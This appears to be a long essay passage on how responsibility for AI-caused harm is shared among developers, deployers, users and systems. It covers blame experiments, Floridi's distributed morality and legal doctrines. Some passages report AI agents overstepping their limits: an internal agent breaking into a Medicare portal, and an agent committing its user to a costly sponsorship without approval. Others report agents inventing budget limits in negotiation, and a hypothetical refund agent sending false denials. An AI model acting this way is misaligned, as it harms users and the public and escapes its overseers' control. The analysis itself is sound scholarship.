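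*Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025) tested whether grammar alone can change how much responsibility people assign. The 122 participants read either that a medical chatbot, Dr. A.I., "made an error" or that a dangerous recommendation "was generated by" it. In a statistical model that adjusted for experience with AI, participants assigned the company less responsibility under the first wording. But the unadjusted average was higher under that wording (72 out of 100, compared with 69), so it would be unwise to rely on this result. Participants were strikingly divided about the chatbot's responsibility, which they rated 49 on average, though the most common ratings were 0, 50 and 100.

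Separate ratings can also reveal shifts, but the user may be the one who benefits. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped safety tests, ratings of the user fell, while ratings of the AI system hardly changed and were about as high as the developer's. Describing the AI system as two components, a language model that planned and a tool that acted, cut the user's blame from 50 to 28. Most people also seem to hold the company responsible when nothing discourages them from doing so. In one scenario in *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a chatbot feigned authority, and 22 participants held the company responsible, 8 the language model and 2 the user.

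Nguyen and colleagues tested how people reassign blame when they can't assign it to a machine. They asked 199 people to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had accidentally caused harm, and to divide the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the system, the user and the system itself. Of the 190 who passed the checks on both their cases, 69 (36 percent) gave the system some of the fault at least once. One gave it 65 percent "because it deleted important business data without checking with anyone first". The researchers then told the participants that an AI system can't bear fault in law, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

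Three participants first divided the fault in the same way: 10 percent to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the system. When the system no longer shared the fault, one participant moved its 15 percent to the company. Another raised the remaining shares in proportion, to 12 for the victim, 47 for the company and 41 for the user. The third assigned 25 to the victim, 30 to the company and 45 to the user, so the company's share was smaller than when the system was included.

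In 73 percent of the judgements that had blamed the system, at least part of the system's share of the blame moved to the victim or the user. The figure is 27 percent if we count only increases beyond proportional scaling. Some of these changes may just be second thoughts, since no group divided the fault among three parties from the start. But blame moved to the victim often enough to be a concern for the refund agent's customers, because a juror who can no longer blame the model might decide that the customer should have read the refund policy.

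## How responsibility is shared among developers, deployers and systems

If jurors aren't allowed to blame the refund agent, they have to assign its share of the blame to someone else, even though there may be nobody else who deserves it by the usual standards.

We normally hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they knew enough about how it would behave and had enough control to prevent the harm. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias pointed out that a machine that keeps learning after its sale can change the rules it follows, so its maker may be unable to predict what it does and its operator may be unable to stop it. He concluded that it would be unjust to hold either of them responsible for some of what such machines do, and he called this problem the responsibility gap.

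Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that armies shouldn't use weapons that choose their own targets. He thinks somebody must be answerable for deaths in war, and that nobody would be answerable for the deaths these weapons cause. Suppose a robot aircraft bombs soldiers who have already surrendered. Its programmer may have warned the army that it could choose the wrong targets, the commander didn't choose this one, and nobody can punish the aircraft because it can't suffer.

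People who release a machine knowing that they can't predict it can be held responsible for that choice, so both arguments move rather quickly from "nobody could predict this" to "nobody is responsible". The refund agent is also more predictable than Matthias's machines, because its weights are fixed. Nobody could have predicted which hundred customers it would mislead, but the retailer could have found the pattern by running a few thousand old claims through it.

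The harder problem with the refund agent is that each party did something that looked harmless. Suppose the developer didn't know about the cost target, and the retailer didn't know that the developer had rewarded short conversations. Neither had the information that would have worried them.

### Harmless acts with a harmful sum

In *Distributed Morality in an Information Society*, Floridi (2012) uses the term "distributed morality" for the idea that good and evil can come from a combination of acts that are individually neutral. He introduces it with an example about knowledge. One person knows only that the car is in the garage or Jill took it, and another knows only that the car isn't in the garage. Neither knows that Jill took the car, but together they have enough information to work it out.

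Most of Floridi's examples involve good outcomes. In one, a British bank issued credit cards that gave a charity 25 pence for every £100 a customer spent. Each purchase contributed little, but between 1994 and 2007 the cards linked to Oxfam contributed £3 million. Floridi describes such purchases as below a moral threshold, meaning their effects are too small to count as good or evil until enough of them add up.

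In *Faultless responsibility*, Floridi (2016) asks who is responsible when several agents' actions add up to something evil. He argues that ethics has mostly missed this question because it looks for intentions, which don't carry over from acts to their effects. If Alice means to cause *a*, and *a* causes *b*, it doesn't follow that she means to cause *b*. Likewise, if Alice means to cause *a*, Bob means to cause *b*, and *a* and *b* together cause *C*, it doesn't follow that they mean to cause *C*. With the refund agent, *a* could be the developer's reward for short conversations, *b* the retailer's cost target and *C* the false messages.

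According to Floridi, moral philosophers have mainly wanted to decide which individuals deserve reward or punishment. Punishing people for something they didn't intend seems arbitrary, so philosophers look for individual intentions, and when they find none behind *C*, they hold no one responsible.

This is a little unfair to the philosophers, because ordinary morality also blames people for carelessness. A nurse who forgets to check a dose didn't intend the overdose, but we can hold the nurse responsible without a new theory. Floridi's question is pressing only when nobody intended the harm or was careless. That may be true of the two firms, but it is less clear for the reviewer, who read only complaints and could have realised that people who believe a false message don't complain.

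### Ranking states instead of motives

Floridi proposes instead to judge what happens to the patient, the person or thing an action affects. He compares judging the agent, the action or the patient to looking at the cook, the cooking or the cooked.

To show that the last option makes sense, Floridi uses a finite-state automaton, the kind of model that can describe a vending machine. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of inputs, and a function that gives the next state for each combination of state and input. His example has four states, *S*₁ to *S*₄, and three inputs. He stipulates that *S*₁ is evil, *S*₂ and *S*₃ are neutral, and *S*₄ is good. If the system is in *S*₂ and receives the second input, it goes to *S*₁. We can call this a change for the worse without knowing who or what supplied the input, or why.

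A refund claim works in much the same way. It can be wrongly refused by the retailer (*S*₁), just submitted (*S*₂), under review (*S*₃) or paid (*S*₄). A false message moves the claim from *S*₂ to *S*₁, whatever went on inside the sender.

As with the entropy ordering, somebody has to rank the states before Floridi's method can allocate responsibility. Floridi counts this as an advantage because the method then works with any ranking, but it would work equally well with a bad ranking. A retailer that ranked states only by refund costs could use the same method to make false messages more common.

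### The allocation rule

Floridi treats the people and machines that together cause an outcome as if they were a neural network. Past events and choices are the input, the agents are the nodes in the middle layers, and the combined action is the output. To be a node, an agent must be autonomous, interact with others and learn from the interactions, which are the three criteria from 2004 again. Floridi then gives five steps:

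1. Identify the combined action.
2. Identify the network of agents that caused it.
3. Make every agent in the network equally and maximally responsible for it, at least by default.
4. Correct the action.
5. Repeat until the outcome is satisfactory.

The third step combines ideas from three fields, including back propagation, the usual method for training neural networks. Back propagation works backward from an error in the output to calculate how much a slight change in each weight would change the error, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. In Floridi's version, responsibility is traced back from the bad outcome to the agents, and laws, codes of conduct and incentives adjust the agents' behavior.

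The analogy with back propagation is loose, because Floridi's rule starts by giving every agent the same, maximal share of responsibility. Back propagation does almost the opposite, correcting each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. If the error rises by 0.4 for each unit of one weight and by 0.01 for each unit of another, the first weight gets a correction forty times as large.

That part of the rule is inspired by strict liability, the legal doctrine that makes people answer for certain kinds of damage whether or not they were at fault, though Floridi says he is not adopting the doctrine itself. He also distinguishes his view from corporate liability, because he assigns responsibility to each agent in the network rather than to the network as a whole.

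The remaining idea, common knowledge, comes from logic. A group has common knowledge of a rule if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A public announcement can make a rule common knowledge. If all the agents know that they will all be held responsible for a bad outcome, they may restrain themselves and one another, which may prevent the outcome.

### Three cyclists and four boats

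An agent can escape responsibility by showing that it was not involved in what led to the outcome. Floridi illustrates the rule and its exceptions with two Dutch Supreme Court decisions.

Dutch law allowed two cyclists to ride side by side, but not three. In 1948, after a third cyclist joined two others, the court held each of the three entirely responsible, because any of them could easily have put things right. The law also allowed up to three boats to moor side by side on a stretch of river. In 1931, after a fourth boat joined three others, the court held only the fourth responsible, because the others would have found it much harder to fix the problem.

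The boat example doesn't fit the escape clause. All four boats were involved, since there can't be a row of four without the first three. The first three were excused because they couldn't easily do anything about the fourth. Floridi accepts this elsewhere in the paper, suggesting that responsibility be allocated in proportion to an agent's ability to avoid the outcome. That is sensible, but it brings back control, one of the conditions that created the responsibility gap. If no agent had any control, none would be responsible, and the gap would reopen.

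### Four contributors to a false message

The refund agent's network contains at least three people or firms, plus the model itself if it qualifies.

| | Contribution | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer** | Rewarded short, agreeable conversations | Tested the model with a cost target before selling it |
| **Retailer** | Put the model to use and gave it a cost target | Deleted the target, or compared refusals of large and small claims |
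| **Reviewer** | Read only complaints | Read a random sample of conversations |
| **Refund agent** | Sent the messages | Nothing, unless somebody changed its instructions or retrained it |

When the retailer deleted the cost target, 80 of the 100 false messages disappeared. Suppose the same 80 would also have disappeared if the retailer had kept the target but used a version of the model without the training for short conversations. Then either firm alone could have prevented all 80. There is no fact about which 40 would belong to the developer and which 40 to the retailer, so it would make no sense to divide them that way. This is a good argument for the third step. When several contributions are each necessary for a harm, it is more accurate to hold each contributor responsible for all of the harm than for half of it.

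The retailer is also in the network for the other 20 messages because it deployed the model to customers, but it can't correct those messages by deleting the target. So the second step has to be repeated for each kind of failure.

How much the reviewer could have done to catch the false messages depends on the job. If the reviewer had spent perhaps a day checking a random sample of 60 of the 2,000 entitled claims against the policy, the sample would have had a better than 95 percent chance of including at least one false message. But if the retailer sent only complaints and refused to provide anything else, the reviewer could have done very little.

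### Whether full responsibility is fair

Floridi partly accepts the objection that it's unfair to hold people responsible for something they neither intended nor could have foreseen. He says some responsibility is tragic, and cites the legal philosopher Tony Honoré's view that people can be responsible for the outcomes of their actions even when they were just unlucky. In less tragic cases, he thinks fair warning makes up for some of the unfairness. The cyclists, for example, know the rule before they set out.

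How good this reply is depends on what "responsible" means. Floridi at one point explains it as being "blameable/praisable" for the state of the system, but later he says the purpose is to prevent evil, not to blame or punish. If faultless responsibility includes blame, the objection succeeds, because blaming people who did nothing wrong is unfair even if they had fair warning. If it only means having to help put things right, it is much easier to accept, just as nobody thinks it's unfair that the man who took the wrong coat has to give it back.

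Floridi also responds to the objection that his rule is unrealistic. We already blame presidents, generals and chief executives for mistakes they knew nothing about, and he thinks his proposal only spreads responsibility more finely. But leaders usually get power and a good salary in return for taking that risk, and the reviewer gets neither. Floridi concedes in a note that a successful executive can risk challenging the boss or resigning, while a young employee often can't, and says people will have to judge the circumstances.

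The rule also covers victims, which is a more awkward problem. A customer who believed the false message and gave up her claim is autonomous, interacts with others and can learn, and giving up the claim contributed to her loss. Taken literally, the rule makes her fully responsible for that loss unless she can show that she wasn't involved, and she plainly was. The exception for the boats may not help her, because she could have looked up the refund policy. To exclude her, Floridi would need to say that she was entitled to believe what the retailer told her. That seems right, but it depends on what the retailer owed her, which a rule based only on causes can't determine.

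### Whether it deters

Holding everybody fully responsible can work better than dividing the responsibility. The 80 messages that depended on the cost target denied $8,000 of claims. Suppose the developer, the retailer and the reviewer could each have prevented them with $3,000 worth of testing. If they expect to split the $8,000 equally, each stands to lose $2,667, which is less than the testing costs, so none has a financial reason to do it. Each does have a financial reason to test if it expects to answer for the whole $8,000.

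The rule can also lead to too much precaution. If all three do the testing without consulting one another, they spend $9,000 to prevent $8,000 of damage. Floridi expects problems of this kind. Some cyclists might never ride in pairs, just to be safe, and reckless people might rely on others' caution, as fast drivers do on a motorway. He suggests also holding reckless agents individually responsible, adjusting the incentives, and letting cautious people put pressure on careless ones. He also worries that the rule could discourage innovation, and suggests something like insurance for agents who take reasonable risks.

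The cyclists can see a third cyclist coming, but the two firms have no such warning. The developer may know that it will answer for any harm without knowing that the retailer has set a cost target, so common knowledge of the rule doesn't guarantee knowledge of the danger. The rule does give the developer a reason to ask, since it could no longer use its ignorance as an excuse. This is probably the best thing about the proposal, but it depends on agents that can ask questions.

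### What the system can answer for

The refund agent may not belong in the network, because nodes have to learn from their interactions and the agent doesn't. The developer, the retailer and the reviewer would then bear all the responsibility.

If the retailer instead lets the model keep learning from customers, the model qualifies, and the third step makes it as responsible as the retailer. But it has no money to repay anyone, and Floridi and Sanders said in 2004 that blaming such a thing makes no sense. Announcing that everyone will answer for the outcome doesn't improve its behavior either, unless someone puts the announcement in its instructions, in which case the instruction causes the improvement.

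The remaining part of responsibility is correction, which developers literally carry out by backpropagation when they train a model. In this sense, calling a model responsible would mean that it is one of the things that should change when the outcome is bad. That is true and useful, but a thermostat with a faulty sensor also needs to change, so it would be clearer to say that the people are responsible and the model needs fixing.

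### From parents to contributors

Floridi has come to assign more responsibility to the people who make artificial agents. In 2001 he and Sanders compared developers to parents, who aren't normally guilty of their children's crimes. In 2004 they recommended identifying a machine as the source of an evil when no person was clearly at fault. In 2012 Floridi still described artificial agents as acting "independently of the humans who engineered them", though he also wanted ethics to examine the agents' design, deployment and control. By 2016 he held every designer and user who contributed to a distributed evil fully responsible for it by default.

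The discussion of pets shows the change. Damage by a pet was an example in 2001 of evil for which nobody deserves blame, but in 2016 the law's treatment of animals was a model for ethics because it holds the keeper responsible for what the animal does.

The change in Floridi's position is partly one of vocabulary. In 2004, being the source of an action made an agent accountable but not responsible. In 2016, he calls that accountability "responsibility" and adds that whoever has it must help to improve the outcome. He hasn't concluded that engineers intend what their programs do. The two views are compatible, since a dog's owner may have to pay for treating a bite even if nobody deserves blame for it.

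But the practical advice is different. A retailer that had read only the earlier papers could name the model as the source of the false messages and feel it had dealt with the moral question, while one that had read the later paper would have to explain what it was going to do about the cost target. The later advice is better, and most of it would still apply if we stopped calling the model a moral agent.

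### Ethics sinks

Some critics think that calling machines moral agents is harmful in itself. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* describes an "ethics sink", a responsibility gap that people don't notice because they have wrongly treated something as a moral agent.

The paper uses government bureaucracy to explain the danger. Officials give up some freedom to act on their own convictions, and in return carry little blame for decisions that follow the rules. This is acceptable because responsibility moves up a chain to somebody voters can remove. If people treat an AI system in the middle of the chain as a moral agent, responsibility can stop at the system, which no penalty will influence. The paper compares Floridi and Sanders's sanctions for artificial agents to swatting flies, which doesn't make flies moral agents.

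The paper also holds that ethics sinks result from decisions about how to design a system and the office that uses it, and so aren't inevitable. Staff can often check a model's output without understanding how the model works. For example, if a model marks the disputed points in two documents, a person can read the documents and see whether it found them. A human overseer who can't check the output can become what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", somebody who takes the blame for a machine they couldn't control. The refund agent's reviewer would have been one if the retailer had given the reviewer only complaints and then fired them for missing the false messages.

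Defenders of mind-less morality can reply that accountability isn't a fixed quantity. Even if the model is the source of a false message, the retailer may be no less responsible for setting the target, just as the developer's full responsibility for the 80 messages doesn't reduce the retailer's. The experiments on blame give this reply some support, since blame moved away from companies most clearly when participants had to divide a fixed total. The bureaucracy paper accepts that Floridi and Sanders's model doesn't structurally conflict with its own, because both leave people in charge of steering and overseeing the machines.

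The reply is logically correct, but it doesn't remove the danger. Somebody has to pay the fixed total of $9,200 that the misled customers claimed, and a company that would rather not pay has a reason to talk about what the model did. Whether this succeeds probably depends more on whether anyone kept records of who set the target than on what philosophers call the model.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into a website of Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

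| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent, which is researching medical spending, fails to get non-public data from a health institute and then hacks into the Medicare statistics portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach, after a review covering billions of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia provides for security tip-offs from the public |
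| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email, almost 36 hours later |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has the vulnerability |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's main cybersecurity and AI safety officials learn of it |

The email came 83 days after the breach, and OpenAI's security team knew about the breach for at least the last 29 of those days. Nothing in this record shows that anyone at the company knew during the first weeks.

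The email reported that the model had read parts of program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model saw patients' records or deleted anything. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct implications minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Floridi and Sanders define evil by severe damage, so it is harder for them to explain why such an incident would be unacceptable, though they could answer that the agent might have done much worse. The judgment is easier to explain if we compare the agent to the man who naps in a stranger's house, since neither had a right to be there.

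The delay leaves no responsibility gap, because people at OpenAI knew what had happened, could have telephoned the Australian government, and instead emailed a public inbox four weeks later. The breach is closer to Matthias's problem, because nobody told the agent to hack anything and perhaps nobody could have predicted that it would choose Medicare. But the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and somebody had decided to run it that way. How much they knew about the risk isn't public. The government commissioned a review but, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes, released only its recommendations and not its findings.

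Talk of machine agency did not shelter OpenAI from responsibility in this case, where one would expect to see such an effect. The government's press release referred to "a rogue AI agent" but also called OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised both for what its models did and for its own response. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the models had accessed the sites "in ways they were not directed to" and that this should not have happened. Kwon attributed the conduct to the models, and the company still answered for it, as defenders of mind-less morality say it should.

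It was an easy test, though, because one company had both built and deployed the agent, so it had nobody else to blame. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that at the same hearing, Dave Orr of Anthropic said the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of its own transcripts and found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems. But Orr couldn't say whether customers had used Anthropic's models to gain such access, citing a policy of not retaining their data. There are good reasons for this policy, including customers' privacy, but it also means that if a customer's agent broke into a portal, the developer might have no record of it, and the investigation would depend on what the customer had kept. An ethics sink is more likely there than when one company has all the logs.

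Floridi's rule gives the stranger result that Services Australia is, by default, as responsible for the breach as OpenAI. The agency is part of the network because the breach depended on its server, which would carry out instructions sent through its public reporting page without a password. It can't use the boats' excuse either, since its staff confirmed the flaw within days of reading about it and were soon fixing it. It seems right that the agency should have secured its server, but it also seems less responsible for the break-in than the company whose agent broke in, just as someone who leaves a window open is less responsible than the burglar.

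The Australian government is considering a less demanding standard than Floridi's rule. The review recommended exploring a criminal offence for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent harm from a model it develops, if the model "engages in harmful conduct". This wording attributes the conduct to the model and the failure to the company, so neither reduces the other. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Under the proposed offence, a company could still make a version of that argument. If it had taken every reasonable step and its model broke in anyway, it would not have committed the offence, but under Floridi's rule it would still be fully responsible.

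## How the law assigns wrongs where there is no intention

The proposed Australian offence differs from Floridi's rule in much the way that negligence differs from strict liability, and courts have long used both. A court can find someone liable under either without asking what they intended, so legal practice is a good test of whether people can judge conduct without looking into minds. Four doctrines matter most for machines:

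- Strict liability: Someone who keeps a tiger must pay for the damage it does, however careful they were. The victim has to prove the damage and its cause, but not any fault.
- Negligence: People are liable for harm they cause by failing to take the care that a reasonable person would take. The standard is external, so a driver who honestly did their best can still be negligent.
- An employer's liability for employees: An employer must pay for the wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. Lawyers call this *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer".
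- Corporate criminal liability: A company can be guilty of a crime although it has no mind of its own. Courts attribute an employee's state of mind to the company, or sometimes add together what several employees knew.

Strict liability and negligence can apply without a guilty state of mind, but the other two doctrines often depend on an employee's. If a clerk knowingly lies to customers about refunds, a court can hold the retailer liable for the fraud. If a language model gives customers the same false information, there may be no employee who knew it was false, and a fraud claim could fail for that reason.

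### Risky agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) worry that companies could escape liability in this way. They regard AI programs as agents that act for people and create risks, but don't have intentions as humans do. They think nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with a program. They recommend two strategies that courts already use elsewhere.

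One strategy is to ascribe an intention to the program, by presuming it intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. The other is to apply an objective standard. Where a human defendant's liability would depend on purpose, knowledge or recklessness, a court would ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program acted reasonably. Under both strategies, people and firms are liable.

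Ayres and Balkin also explain why some laws make intentions matter. An American public figure who sues for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. This rule protects some harmful speech so that people won't be afraid to join public debate. A program has no liberty to protect and no fear of lawsuits, but its developer does fear them and might make the model refuse to discuss real people at all. That is a reason to prefer negligence to strict liability here, because a careful developer could then let the model discuss them.

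The presumption of intention seems too broad if we take it literally. The American rule that Ayres and Balkin cite treats people as intending results they know to be certain or substantially certain, but a foreseeable result can be much less likely. It is foreseeable that a popular chatbot will sometimes say something false about somebody, so the presumption would treat its mistakes as deliberate lies.

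Ayres and Balkin use the objective standard in their main example. Suppose A asks a language model to list B's crimes, and the model invents several, with dates. Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to ask whether the model acted with malice. They also reject the comparison with a careless journalist, because models don't investigate sources before they answer. They compare the model instead to a defectively designed product.

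The model's designers would have a duty to choose training material carefully, test the model, filter its output and fix new problems. They would also have to warn users, but a warning wouldn't excuse a careless design. If one company trained the model, another adapted it and a third offered it to the public, each would owe a duty that fits its role. If A publishes the list, A can be liable too, and should have checked it first.

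### The radio host's lawsuit

In a real case with similar facts, the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT in 2023 to summarise a legal complaint, and it falsely said that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of fraud and embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, in what Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes as apparently the first lawsuit over defamation by a chatbot. In May 2025, the judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

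According to *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (Dori, 2025), the judge found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the summary as fact. ChatGPT had displayed a warning to Riehl that it couldn't open the link to the complaint. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (Goldman) quotes the judge's further point that Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT produced fabricated information.

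The judge also found no fault. OpenAI had offered evidence that it led the industry in reducing such errors, while Walters had offered none about what a reasonable publisher would have done. As a public figure, he had to prove actual malice, and Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that he couldn't because he hadn't shown even negligence. He hadn't shown any damage either.

The judge looked for fault in OpenAI's conduct rather than in ChatGPT's "mind", as Ayres and Balkin recommend, but she compared OpenAI to a publisher, not a product designer. The ruling does little to help the refund agent's retailer, because its customers received no such warnings and had good reason to believe what a retailer told them about its own refunds.

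### Intent as a tool

Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* that legal intent is a tool for deciding who is bound by an agreement, who deserves blame and who should have guarded against a risk, and that it was never simply a report of what someone was thinking. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said he had been joking. The court held him to the agreement because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed that he was serious.

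This account fits contracts better than crimes. Gervais and Nay point out that criminal courts also infer intent from outward conduct, but those courts are still trying to establish whether the intent exists. Gervais and Nay accept that criminal law is harder for their view. They would not attribute criminal intent to machines, because punishment presupposes something that people can meaningfully blame.

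Legal questions about AI systems can be separated into three layers. Status concerns whether a system is a legal person with rights. Attribution concerns whose conduct an act counts as and whether courts should treat it as intentional. Governance concerns how to manage the risk through regulation, insurance and compensation. A court can therefore treat a program's conduct as intentional, and make a company pay for it, without giving the program any rights.

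Gervais and Nay argue that attributing conduct to a program in this way does not amount to making it a legal person, because attribution can vary from one area of law to another. Conduct could count as intentional in a civil claim but not in a criminal one, whereas legal personhood would bring many legal consequences together. Attribution also leaves the liability with a human or a company, while personhood would assign it to a system with no assets.

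They propose five factors for deciding when to treat a system's conduct as intentional:

| Factor | What favours treating conduct as intentional | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Autonomy and initiative** | The system chose means that nobody specified | Nobody told it to send false messages |
| **Goal persistence** | It adapts to obstacles and keeps pursuing its aim | Unclear without longer conversations |
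| **Inducement of reliance** | Its design leads people to trust it | It speaks for the retailer about the retailer's own refunds |
| **Opacity** | Nobody can reconstruct why it acted | The cost target explains about 80 messages but not the other 20 |
| **Deployment context** | It works in a high-risk field or with vulnerable people | Shopping is not usually high-risk, but some customers badly need $100 |

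Autonomy and persistence are evidence of purpose, but opacity isn't, just as an unexplained noise from a boiler isn't evidence that the boiler is making it on purpose. Gervais and Nay include opacity because victims shouldn't have to prove what even the developer can't reconstruct. That is a good reason to shift more of the burden of proof to the developer, but it has little to do with whether the system had a purpose. On their view this is not an objection, because "intentional" is a label that courts apply when the consequences of applying it are justified.

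### Fifty servers and a hundred negotiations

Gervais and Nay ran two experiments to find out whether AI agents behave in ways from which courts usually infer intent. In one, an agent had to build a working web server with a login system. Over 50 trials, the environment produced up to four kinds of failure in random order: missing software, blocked file permissions, conflicts over network ports and corrupted settings.

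The agent never replaced its objective, even in trials where it gave up. When a command failed, it usually tried another approach and almost never just repeated the command. It succeeded more often when all four failures occurred together than when the failures were mild, apparently because the combined failures led it to abandon its tools and start again with a new design, sometimes in a different programming language.

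In the other experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. The buyer's instructions were to keep costs low, stay flexible and get access to the source code. The seller's were to maximise revenue, protect its intellectual property and ensure compliance. Neither had a template or a list of tactics. Every negotiation ended in agreement, typically in fewer than half the permitted rounds, and the agents came up with terms that weren't in their instructions. They also made things up, such as budget limits nobody had given them.

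Sticking to a goal proves little by itself, since a thermostat does that too. The changes of method are better evidence of something like purpose. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, designed, ran and provisionally evaluated the experiments with little human steering. Gervais and Nay present this as a further sign of autonomy, but it also weakens the evidence, because an AI system helped to judge whether AI systems act purposefully.

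The results are more useful for judging people. If agents regularly invent budget limits, a company that lets one negotiate can hardly call the next invented limit a rare accident. Under American criminal law, recklessness typically means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and companies that know about such results will find it harder to claim they were unaware of the risk. This holds whether or not the agents meant to deceive anyone.

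### The Character.AI case

Gervais and Nay use *Garcia v. Character Technologies* to show that courts can deal with such systems without deciding whether they have minds. A fourteen-year-old boy killed himself after becoming intensely attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that offers conversations with invented characters. According to the complaint, the chatbot failed to direct him to help when he expressed suicidal thoughts. The lawsuit alleged that the companies had designed and released a system that was foreseeably dangerous to vulnerable users, especially minors, without alleging that the chatbot intended any harm.

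The defendants described the chatbot as a neutral tool for creative expression and its output as protected speech. In May 2025, the court refused to dismiss the case on those grounds. Gervais and Nay read the decision as based on how the chatbot behaved and whether the companies could have foreseen that users would become dependent on it. On their reading, the chatbot's lack of consciousness didn't settle the matter.

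They rightly warn against reading too much into this, because a court that refuses to dismiss a case has decided only that the allegations, if true, could support a claim. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, notes a January 2026 report that Character.AI and Google had agreed to settle this case and four related ones. *Garcia* is therefore evidence of how a judge was willing to frame the question, but it produced no verdict on whether the design was defective.

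### Whether apparent purpose should matter

Gervais and Nay group Ayres and Balkin with people who deny that AI can have intentions and so always look for a human to hold responsible. This is a little unfair, since Ayres and Balkin would sometimes ascribe intentions to programs as well. Their disagreement is about whether a program's behaviour should affect what a court ascribes to it. Gervais and Nay want courts to look for signs that the program was pursuing something, whereas Ayres and Balkin's presumption depends on which consequences were foreseeable and would apply even to a program that showed no such signs.

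Suppose two retailers use different models, and each model falsely denies 100 refunds. The first model's false denials are spread evenly across large and small claims, while the second's are mostly of large ones. Under Ayres and Balkin's objective standard, a court would ask whether each retailer had taken reasonable care. Under Gervais and Nay's factors, however, the second model's denials could count as intentional, and its retailer might be liable for something like fraud.

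The objective standard is simpler, and customers lose the same amount from a false denial either way. It can also account for a pattern of denials, because a reasonable retailer that sets a cost target would check whether the model had started rejecting expensive claims. Apparent purpose can therefore be evidence of what a firm should have noticed, even if no court calls it intent.

Ramakrishnan takes a third view, that an AI agent has intentions in the relevant sense if it can pursue ends in service of its goals, whether or not it is conscious. These legal scholars disagree about machine intentions much as philosophers do, but they all want to hold people and firms liable.

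### When an agent exceeds its instructions

They disagree more about which people should pay. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses a man who asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed on his behalf to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He couldn't pay, and he ended up spending nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

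Yao would have courts use the interaction log to find and classify the harmful step. If the person controlled each step, the system was a tool, and ordinary product law applies. If the person and the system planned together, responsibility depends on who controlled the means and who relied on whose advice. If the system drifted into pursuing an aim nobody had given it, the user isn't liable and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design. Employment law similarly releases an employer when a worker goes off on a "frolic" of their own, though the victim can still sue the worker.

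The Davos agent was still pursuing its user's aim, but by means he hadn't approved. Yao compares the user to someone who hires an independent contractor and specifies only the result. Such clients are generally not liable for the contractor's methods, so liability might fall on whoever supplied an agent that could make large commitments without asking. Yao's proposed "Reasonable Agent" standard would require such agents to get confirmation before high-risk steps, show how uncertain their advice is, check that they are still pursuing the user's goals, and keep records that nobody can secretly alter.

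Gervais and Nay take nearly the opposite view, that somebody who gives an agent more discretion should usually bear more of the risk because they chose to delegate. Yao's rule seems fairer to a consumer who can't inspect or redesign the product, but Gervais and Nay's seems fairer when a business uses an agent on its own customers, since the business can test the agent and profits from its work. Under Yao's rule, a retailer could reduce its liability by giving its model vaguer instructions.

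Yao reports that a 2025 California law bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves merely by saying that the system acted autonomously.

### Negligence and its gaps

Many legal scholars would replace negligence with stricter rules for AI. Ramakrishnan defends negligence, mainly because language models can do so many things, and harm people in so many ways, that specialised rules won't cover all the harms. Product liability, for example, covers things that companies sell or distribute, so it wouldn't cover a model that a developer runs internally, like the one that broke into the Medicare portal. Strict liability could also discourage developers from releasing useful models, because they would pay for the harm but receive only part of the benefit.

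Holding developers liable for a model as employers are liable for their staff has a different problem. Suppose a model tells somebody that a poisonous mushroom is edible. A court might call the model negligent if it invented the answer. But if it relied on a bad database its developer supplied, the model arguably took reasonable care, so the developer would escape this form of liability despite being at fault. Ramakrishnan concludes that courts should ask whether the developer behaved reasonably, not whether the model did.

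Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, also thinks existing law needs only targeted changes, but is more willing to treat AI as a product and would classify inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect.

Negligence law has a serious gap of its own, since it generally imposes no duty to protect strangers from purely financial loss. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a famous stock trader's parrot that escapes and starts making plausible remarks about the markets. Somebody who trades on its advice and loses money can't sue the trader for negligence. The same rule would protect a careless developer whose model defrauds somebody.

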